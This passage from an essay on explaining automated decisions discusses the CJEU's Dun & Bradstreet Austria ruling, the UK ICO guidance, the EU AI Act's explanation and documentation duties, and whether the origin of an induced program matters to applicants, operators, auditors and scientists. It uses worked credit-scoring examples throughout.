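Bashir and colleagues still call user studies the "gold standard" and recommend LINT as a cheap aid while developing a system. Kohler and colleagues cite surveys which argue that researchers should test every belief about interpretability with particular users, for a particular application, but they used automatic measures because user studies are costly. A study of programmatic policies may also need participants who understand both programming and the task. Automatic measures could reduce the cost by helping researchers choose a few programs to test with people.

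## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Researchers gave the people in these experiments their rules, but someone whose application is refused by an automated system must ask the company for an explanation, and the company may reply that its method is secret. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

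### A good score and a refusal

A mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court and argued that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

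The agency had told CK her score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency gave her no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, ruled that the agency had done enough. CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court.

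That court had to work out exactly what the agency must hand over, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the score the agency had sent her indicated very good credit, yet its assessment had led the phone company to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much CK was entitled to know and whether trade secrecy could limit that.

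Before it answered, the CJEU decided another credit-scoring case, *SCHUFA*, in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score to accept or refuse someone. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation even though its client sends the refusal.

### What the Court requires

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, easily accessible and intelligible. Its main purpose is to let people use their GDPR rights to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it.

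The Court ruled that a company can't comply just by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or just by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't refuse on the ground that its calculations are too complex to explain. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

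The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, in which the agency would tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide what would be enough for CK.

The judges also considered the mismatch between CK's good score and the phone company's refusal. If the agency had produced a separate profile for the company, CK was entitled to see it. The agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the score it had sent her.

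CK got less help with checking the explanation herself. The Court confirmed that she could see her personal data and check that it was correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list or give her a right to other people's scores. The agency would break the rule if it explained a procedure it had not applied, but CK would probably need a court or a regulator to expose this.

### Showing a secret to a judge

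Under EU law, information is a trade secret if specialists in the field don't generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Protecting the company's secrets can't justify withholding everything.

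If the secret were an induced program, a judge might read all of it and show the applicant only an explanation of her own result. This is an inference from the ruling, and it would protect her only if someone ran the program on her data and compared the result with the explanation. Even then, the company might have used a different program when it refused her. The past scores that the Austrian expert asked for would help, because a judge could check whether the program reproduces them.

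### A letter about ten rules

Suppose another phone company decides applications with a program that an inducer learned from its customers' payment records. It has ten rules:

```
score = 40
if age < 25:                   score -= 8
if age >= 40:                  score += 6
if months_at_address < 12:     score -= 10
if months_at_address >= 60:    score += 7
if addresses_in_3_years > 2:   score -= 6
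if area_default_rate > 0.08:   score -= 9
if open_contracts >= 4:        score -= 5
if unpaid_bills > 0:           score -= 15
if months_on_file < 6:         score -= 7
if months_on_file >= 24 and unpaid_bills == 0: score += 12

approve if score >= 40, otherwise refuse
```

The company refuses a 34-year-old woman and sends her this code. She can follow most of the lines, but she doesn't know what the company has recorded about her. She never gave it an `area_default_rate` and can't look one up. To find out why it refused her, she would need all her recorded values and have to work through ten rules, seven of which don't affect her score. The Prolog students in Muggleton and colleagues' trials could apply rules they had just read, but many phone customers have never seen code.

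A letter like this one would probably meet the Court's requirements:

> We refused your application because you scored 33 points and we require 40. Every applicant starts with 40. You lost 10 points because our records show that you have lived at your address for 8 months, and we deduct points for less than 12. You lost 9 because 9.1% of our customers in your postcode area have failed to pay a bill, and we deduct points above 8%. You gained 12 because you have no unpaid bills and we have held records about you for five years. We also checked your age, your number of recent addresses (two) and your other phone contracts (one), but they did not change your score. We would have approved your application if you had lived at your address for 12 months (43 points), or if the figure for your area had been 8% or less (42 points). You can tell us if any of these records are wrong, and you can also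 ask a member of staff to review the decision.

The applicant can use this letter to contest the decision. If she has lived at her address for three years, she can prove it and raise her score to 43. She can also object to losing points for her neighbours' unpaid bills. If she does neither, she knows she could apply again in four months.

The conclusion that the code alone would not be enough is an inference, because the Court objected to sending a "complex" formula and has not ruled on a program of ten short rules. A judge might accept the code if the company filled in the applicant's values beside each rule. But the code would still have to be intelligible to the applicant, and the letter is more likely to meet that requirement.

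The counterfactuals need care too. The table shows what happens to her score under four conditions.

| Condition | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her records as they are | 33 | refuse |
| 12 months at her address | 43 | approve |
| Her area's figure is 8% or less | 42 | approve |
| She moves to an area where the figure is 8% or less | 36 | refuse |

The letter is right that a lower figure for her area would have changed the result. But if she moved to an area with a lower figure, she would have a third address in three years and lose another 6 points. A statement about how different data would have changed a decision is not necessarily good advice on what to do next.

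A company could also mention only the counterfactual that suits it. Its letter could truthfully say only that she needed 12 months at her address, and she wouldn't learn that her postcode had counted against her. The Court requires that people understand which of their data a company used. This should prevent the omission, at least if a judge treats the requirement as separate from the suggestion about counterfactuals.

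Some other readers would find the letter a poor substitute for the program. The letter doesn't show that people under 25 lose 8 points, because this rule didn't affect the applicant. A consumer group that wanted to know how the company treats young people would need the program or many letters.

### Explaining a model that is still secret

If the ten rules were a surrogate program, the company would find it harder to comply, because a letter based on them would describe a procedure it hadn't applied, unless the surrogate happened to work the same way as the model. On this reading, misleading rule lists like the ones LaundryML found would violate the legal requirement even if they matched most of the model's decisions.

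The company could still produce accurate counterfactuals without a surrogate by changing one item in the applicant's record, running its real model again and reporting the new decision. This works for a neural network as well as for ten rules, so the Court's suggestion doesn't force companies to use readable models. But the company would also have to explain which data the model used and how, which is harder if nobody understands the model.

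It is less clear whether an applicant can ask where the rules came from. The Vienna court had asked whether CK should receive information on "the origin of the parameters or input variables". For the ten-rule program, this could include how the inducer arrived at a 9-point deduction and whose payment records it used. The CJEU left this out of its answer. It described a right to an explanation of how a company uses a person's own data to obtain a result. A company can give that explanation without describing the search that produced its program.

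The safer reading is that the ruling allows a company to keep its training data, its objective and the programs it rejected hidden from the applicant, because the Court did not say that the company must explain them. There is some room for a wider reading, since the Court also wrote that the right covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles. An applicant could argue that she cannot understand a deduction for her postcode without knowing the reason for it.

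### Process and outcome in the UK guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, counts more of the learning process as part of an explanation. Its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, advises organisations on how to explain such decisions to the people they affect. One part, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which give the reasons for a particular decision, from process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and used its system responsibly.

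The ICO applies this distinction to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. For the ten-rule program, three of them might include the following.

| Type | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | why the company chose a rule-based program and how it prepares its letters | why the applicant scored 33 |
| Data | where the payment records came from and how the company divided them for training and testing | the 8 months and the 9.1%, and their sources |
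| Fairness | how the company checked whether postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity | whether it treated her like similar applicants |

The sample letter covers most of the outcome column and none of the process column. But a company could give a process-based explanation that describes sensible procedures for choosing data and checking for bias, without disclosing how many programs it tried or how its search scored them. This may reassure applicants, but it gives them little they can use to test the program.

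The ICO doesn't expect every applicant to receive all six types. It advises organisations to consider their audience, since staff, the people affected and auditors may need different levels of detail. Some scholars go further and argue that explaining how a system came about is essential to justifying its decisions.

The law behind the guidance changed on 5 February 2026, when provisions of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes how the Act replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system of safeguards. The ICO put its explanation guidance under review because of the Act. By July 2026 it had removed the notice of this review from its page on types of explanation, which still contained the distinction between process and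 outcome.

The ICO has been preparing separate guidance on automated decisions. In its draft, open for comment until 29 May 2026, the ICO advises against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. This is close to the CJEU's position, although its ruling does not bind UK courts. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that the law firm Burges Salmon describes in *Automated decision making* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO still called its guidance on these subjects "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising.

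### What the EU AI Act gives to applicants and to authorities

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with explanation and documentation separately. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current text. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, from a deployer, which uses one. A company that builds and uses its own scoring program is both a provider and a deployer.

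Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if the deployer based it on a high-risk system and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it would add little for someone like CK, who can already get an explanation under the GDPR. It matters more when an employee makes the final decision, since it isn't limited to fully automated decisions, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out.

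The provider's duty to document is much wider. Article 11 requires technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market, and Annex IV lists its contents. The two sets of information compare as follows.

| | Explanation under Article 86 | Documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | the deployer | the provider |
| Who receives it | the person affected | authorities, on request |
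| The system | its role in the decision | its logic, main design choices and what it optimises |
| The data | no specific requirement | where the training data came from and how the provider selected them |
| Development and testing | no specific requirement | development methods, test procedures and test reports |

An authority could therefore find out whose payment records were used to induce the ten-rule program and what the inducer's search rewarded. A hidden reward like LaundryML's should appear in the documentation, because the provider must state what the system is designed to optimise. But Annex IV doesn't expressly require the provider to include the rejected programs or say how many there were. An authority might need that number to judge how far to trust the program's test results, and would have to argue that the number belongs in the description of the development methods.

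The applicant has no right to this documentation, but other public bodies may be able to use it on her behalf. Under Article 77, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the market supervision authority if they need it for their work. For example, an equality body could request the documentation to investigate the deduction for postcodes.

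Whether the Act covers the ten rules may depend on how the company found them. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and a recital excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. If an employee had written the same rules from experience, the program would probably fall outside the Act. But an inducer learned them from data, so there is a good argument that the Act covers them. The rules would be identical in both cases, so an applicant couldn't tell from reading them whether she had rights under Article 86.

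### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the documentation duties but not Article 86. The rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the duties of their providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in another chapter and keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms.

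Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk does not apply until then. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use on that date, unless the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, it exempts them from the whole Act apart from its prohibitions, so a company that put the ten-rule program into service today and never significantly changed its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. No court has confirmed this reading. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change. Meanwhile, an applicant refused by a fully automated system can still rely on the GDPR and the ruling in CK's case.

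## Whether it matters how a program was found, and to whom

The ruling on CK's credit score covers how an agency used her data, but not where the agency's rules came from. If the rules are good, she may have lost nothing, because people often judge an idea without asking how anyone came up with it.

### Discovery and justification

The chemist August Kekulé said that he pictured benzene as a ring after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. Chemists accept the ring structure because experiments support it, and the dream is no evidence for it. Mizrahi's *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* uses this story to explain a distinction that philosophers usually trace to Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper. How someone arrives at an idea belongs to the context of discovery, and the tests and arguments that support it belong to the context of justification. People who treat an idea's origin as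 settling whether it is true commit the genetic fallacy. One logic textbook gives the example of rejecting the theory of relativity because Einstein was Jewish.

An inducer's search fits the context of discovery well. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes, but a program that gets 10,000 fresh examples right is well supported even if a random change produced it.

The same reasoning can apply to neural networks that nobody understands. Philosophers who defend their use in research point to two cases. In one, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its signature, a number from the algebraic study of knots, but didn't know exactly how. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and its accuracy of about 78% suggested that a connection existed. They then found that three of the measurements mattered most to the network's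 accuracy, used these to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Their first guess failed for some specially constructed knots, so they corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a reader who distrusts the network can still accept the theorem.

In the other case, a neural network predicted where aftershocks occur. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant. This case is weaker than the one about knots because quantities that reproduce a network's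 predictions may also reproduce its mistakes. The improved theory needs independent support from physics and from real aftershocks, but nobody has to understand the network to provide it.

Supporters of this defence accept that it doesn't cover people who treat a network's output as the finding itself or act on it directly. A doctor who gives a patient a network's diagnosis needs reasons for choosing it over another, because the doctor isn't offering it as a hypothesis for someone else to prove. A good record on past cases usually falls short of what a discipline accepts as justification. A loan refusal is similar, because the applicant bears the consequences whether or not anyone tests the decision.

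Mizrahi proposes the stricter rule that scientists may use black boxes to generate ideas but not to confirm them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, makes useful predictions but does not explain how a chain of amino acids folds. Mizrahi argues that nobody can confirm a black box's outputs without knowing how it works, but also that scientists should test its ideas by established methods. The second claim is more plausible, since an experimenter can determine a protein's structure and compare it with the prediction.

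Mizrahi also concedes that if an idea's origin bears on its truth, scientists should assess that origin as part of the justification. An induced program's origin matters in this way, because the number of candidates someone scored on the same examples changes how much a perfect score proves.

### Why the rules are what they are

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two complaints about machine-learned models. A model is inscrutable if people can inspect it but can't understand it. It is nonintuitive if people understand its rules but can't see why those rules would hold. A readable program is no longer inscrutable, but people may still ask why its rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to answer this question, often without acknowledging it.

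Sometimes intuition is enough to spot a problem in what a model has learned. For example, a model that predicted complications from pneumonia had learned that asthma reduces the risk of death. Anyone who knew a little about the two diseases could see that something was wrong. The model had learned this because patients with asthma monitor their breathing, go to hospital earlier and receive faster, more focused treatment. But if the model had linked skin cancer to the risk instead, even experts might not have known whether the link was an accident of the data or a discovery.

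Intuition can also make a false account convincing. Another model was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on whether there was snow in the background. While writing about this case, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal the photos had shown in snow, and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been equally convincing with the animals swapped. In a third case, employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company behind the finding suggested that such people make informed, active choices, which may be right but isn't shown by the finding.

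Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model and to make the documents available, either publicly or when required, for example by a lawsuit. The documents for a credit-scoring model would record whether the lender wanted to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and what the lender does with the model's predictions. One lender might refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 50%, while a credit union might ask its staff to review anyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find vulnerable customers and overcharge them, and nobody could tell this from the model.

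### A threshold of seven months

Suppose a lender deploys a program that an inducer learned from its past loans, and the program contains this line:

```
if months_in_job < 7: refuse
```

The number is strange, but a reader could easily explain it. Many employers have a six-month probation period, and people who have just passed it have safer jobs. The line might instead come from an error in the data or a business choice. The table shows the default rates that the lender's records might contain in each case.

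| Reason for the line | 1 to 5 months in job | 6 months | 7 months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regularity | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| Data error | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| Business choice | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the data-error case, an old application form recorded six months whenever an applicant left the box blank. Many of these applicants had no job and later defaulted. Suppose borrowers recorded at six months make up a quarter of those below seven, and 33% of them default, compared with 5% of the others. The default rate below seven months is then 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 33% = 12%. This matches the rate for the real regularity, so an inducer that can use only one threshold per input could return the same line for both.

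In the business-choice case, time in a job is unrelated to default. The lender sells a more expensive "starter loan" to people in their first six months at work, so the search counted every ordinary loan to them as lost profit.

Tests on more loans from the same records would not reveal the data error if the lender looked only at the overall rates on either side of the threshold, because the new examples would contain the error too. A month-by-month breakdown or a check with applicants' employers would reveal it, but someone would need a reason to look, such as knowing about the old form. Tests would show that the business rule doesn't predict default, but not what the lender uses it for.

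If the line reflects a real regularity, the lender could keep it, though it would still have to consider whether the line is fair. If the line comes from faulty records, the lender should correct them and run the search again. If the line steers people towards a more expensive loan, the lender should have to defend that policy or drop it.

### How far each argument holds

The case for ignoring how a program was found assumes that its origin isn't evidence in itself, that people can test the program without knowing its origin, and that such tests settle everything that needs justifying.

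For a deployed program, the assumption about evidence mostly holds. The seven-month line predicts default equally well whether an inducer or an employee wrote it. Testing it independently is harder than checking a theorem, because a lender sees repayments only from people it approves. Once the lender deploys the line, nobody with less than seven months in a job gets a loan, so the lender can't learn from its new records that the line is wrong unless it approves some of these people as an experiment. Even then, default rates can't show whether it is acceptable to refuse people in order to sell them a more expensive loan.

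Anyone who uses a surrogate program as an explanation needs to justify the claim that it describes the explained model. Anyone who can query the model can measure the program's fidelity without knowing about the search that found it. But high fidelity doesn't establish that the program is faithful, and it can't be used to choose between programs that match the model equally well, so it still matters what the search rewarded.

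Selbst and Barocas's argument also has three premises: rules don't reveal the reasons for them, intuition can't reliably supply those reasons, and documentation can help. The seven-month line supports the premise about rules. A surrogate leaves even more unexplained, because its readers don't know why the model decides as it does or why the inducer described the model this way. The trials with human readers don't count against the premise about intuition, since they mostly tested whether people could apply rules, not whether they could recognise a bad one.

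The premise about documentation is the weakest. Developers can record their choices, but they can't record a problem that nobody has noticed, such as the effect of treatment on the asthma patients. They also may not know why a language model wrote a particular line, as with the last line of c14. And a company can write down better reasons than the ones it had. Selbst and Barocas claim only that evidence of care and thought can sometimes justify a model.

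Much of the disagreement goes away once a program's "origin" is separated into the search that found it, the training data, and the objective. If a program passes a good test on fresh examples, how the search found it has little bearing on how well it predicts. The training data still matter if the test examples share their faults. The objective matters too, because it reflects what someone wanted, and an accuracy test can't show whether they should have wanted it.

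### Proofs that mathematicians have yet to understand

Mathematics provides a clearer example of justification without understanding. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with major consequences for the study of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the whole proof passed Lean's checks and that a separately written checker also found no errors. These results don't depend on how Claude found the proof.

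People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows the numbers to be zero. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof.

Two months before the announcement, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medalists complained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less concerned, noting in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*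 (2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood.

The medallists want to understand the ideas in a proof, and a log of the search might not help them do that. The loan program's problem is different, because anyone can understand its seven-month line, but no theorem defines when refusing a loan is correct.

### Disclosing the process or the software

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, distinguish two things a company can disclose. Process transparency means describing how a system was developed, including its data and the developers' modelling choices. Software transparency means releasing code, which can include the trained system, the code that trained it or both.

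A description of how a system learned can show people where to look for problems. If a self-driving car learned to follow lanes only in sunny places, they know to ask about snow. The description doesn't show whether the car is safe in snow, but people who have the software can test it in different conditions. Reading the software is harder, because a complex system may have millions of lines of code that few people could understand. A short induced program is easier to read, but it doesn't show the data or objective used to produce it.

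Kim and Doshi-Velez also describe checks that don't require anyone to understand the model. A regulator could compare a lender's decisions before and after the lender starts using a program, and might find small disparities that add up over many loans. However, someone has to decide in advance what to measure, and the measurements may not show why a problem occurred.

Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that people affected by a decision also need the reasons behind developers' choices. A description of the training data might say that a lender used five years of its own loans. A process-centric explanation would also say why the lender chose those loans, whom they leave out and what harm this could cause. A rejected applicant or her lawyer could then contest the choice of data as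 well as the rejection. Yurrita and colleagues propose this approach but did not test it on applicants. They say researchers still need to define what people can contest and find ways to measure whether the explanations help them do it.

### What each user needs

A program explains enough for a user if it lets them answer their question. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that a system's builders may ask whether it works as intended, while the people it makes decisions about may ask whether it treats them fairly or how they could get a better result. The table applies this criterion to five kinds of user of a deployed program.

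| User | Question | Does the program answer it? | Facts about learning also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | Why did I get this result, and can I contest it? | Yes for the result, if someone explains how the program used her data | None to correct a record, but the source of the data and the reason for a rule if she contests the rule |
| Operator, such as a loan officer | Should I follow the result in this case? | Partly, by showing which rule applied | Whom the training data covered and how the developers tested the program |
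| Developer | Does the program work as intended, and if not, why? | It shows what the program does, but often not the cause of a fault | The data, objective, search settings and rejected programs |
| Auditor | Are the company's claims true and its choices acceptable? | It allows tests of the decisions | The objective, the choice of data, the number of candidates and the rejected programs |
| Scientist | Is the idea in the program true? | It states a hypothesis that others can test | Which examples the search used, so that a test can use different ones |

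An applicant's needs depend on what she wants to contest. If the lender's records wrongly say that she has been in her job for six months, she can send proof that it has been two years. If she started only four months ago, she has to challenge the seven-month cutoff itself. Her best argument might be that the old form corrupted the data, but she can't learn this from the program. If the program is only a surrogate for the lender's model, someone must also check that the model refused her for the same reason as the program.

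Operators rarely need a log of the search, but they need to know what the data represent. A doctor who read only that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia might send a patient with asthma home. Knowing that the asthma patients in the data had received faster treatment would make this much less likely. Someone who uses a surrogate to interpret a black box also needs to know how well the two agree on cases like the current one.

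Developers need the most detail about how a program was found because they may have to repeat the search to find a fault. Auditors can test the program's accuracy on new examples without this detail, but they need the search's objective and the rejected programs to judge the company's choices.

A scientist can judge whether a program's idea is true while knowing little about where the program came from, as the theorem about knots shows. The program's origin matters more when the scientist is studying the learning process itself, as Kumar and colleagues were when they tested coding agents.
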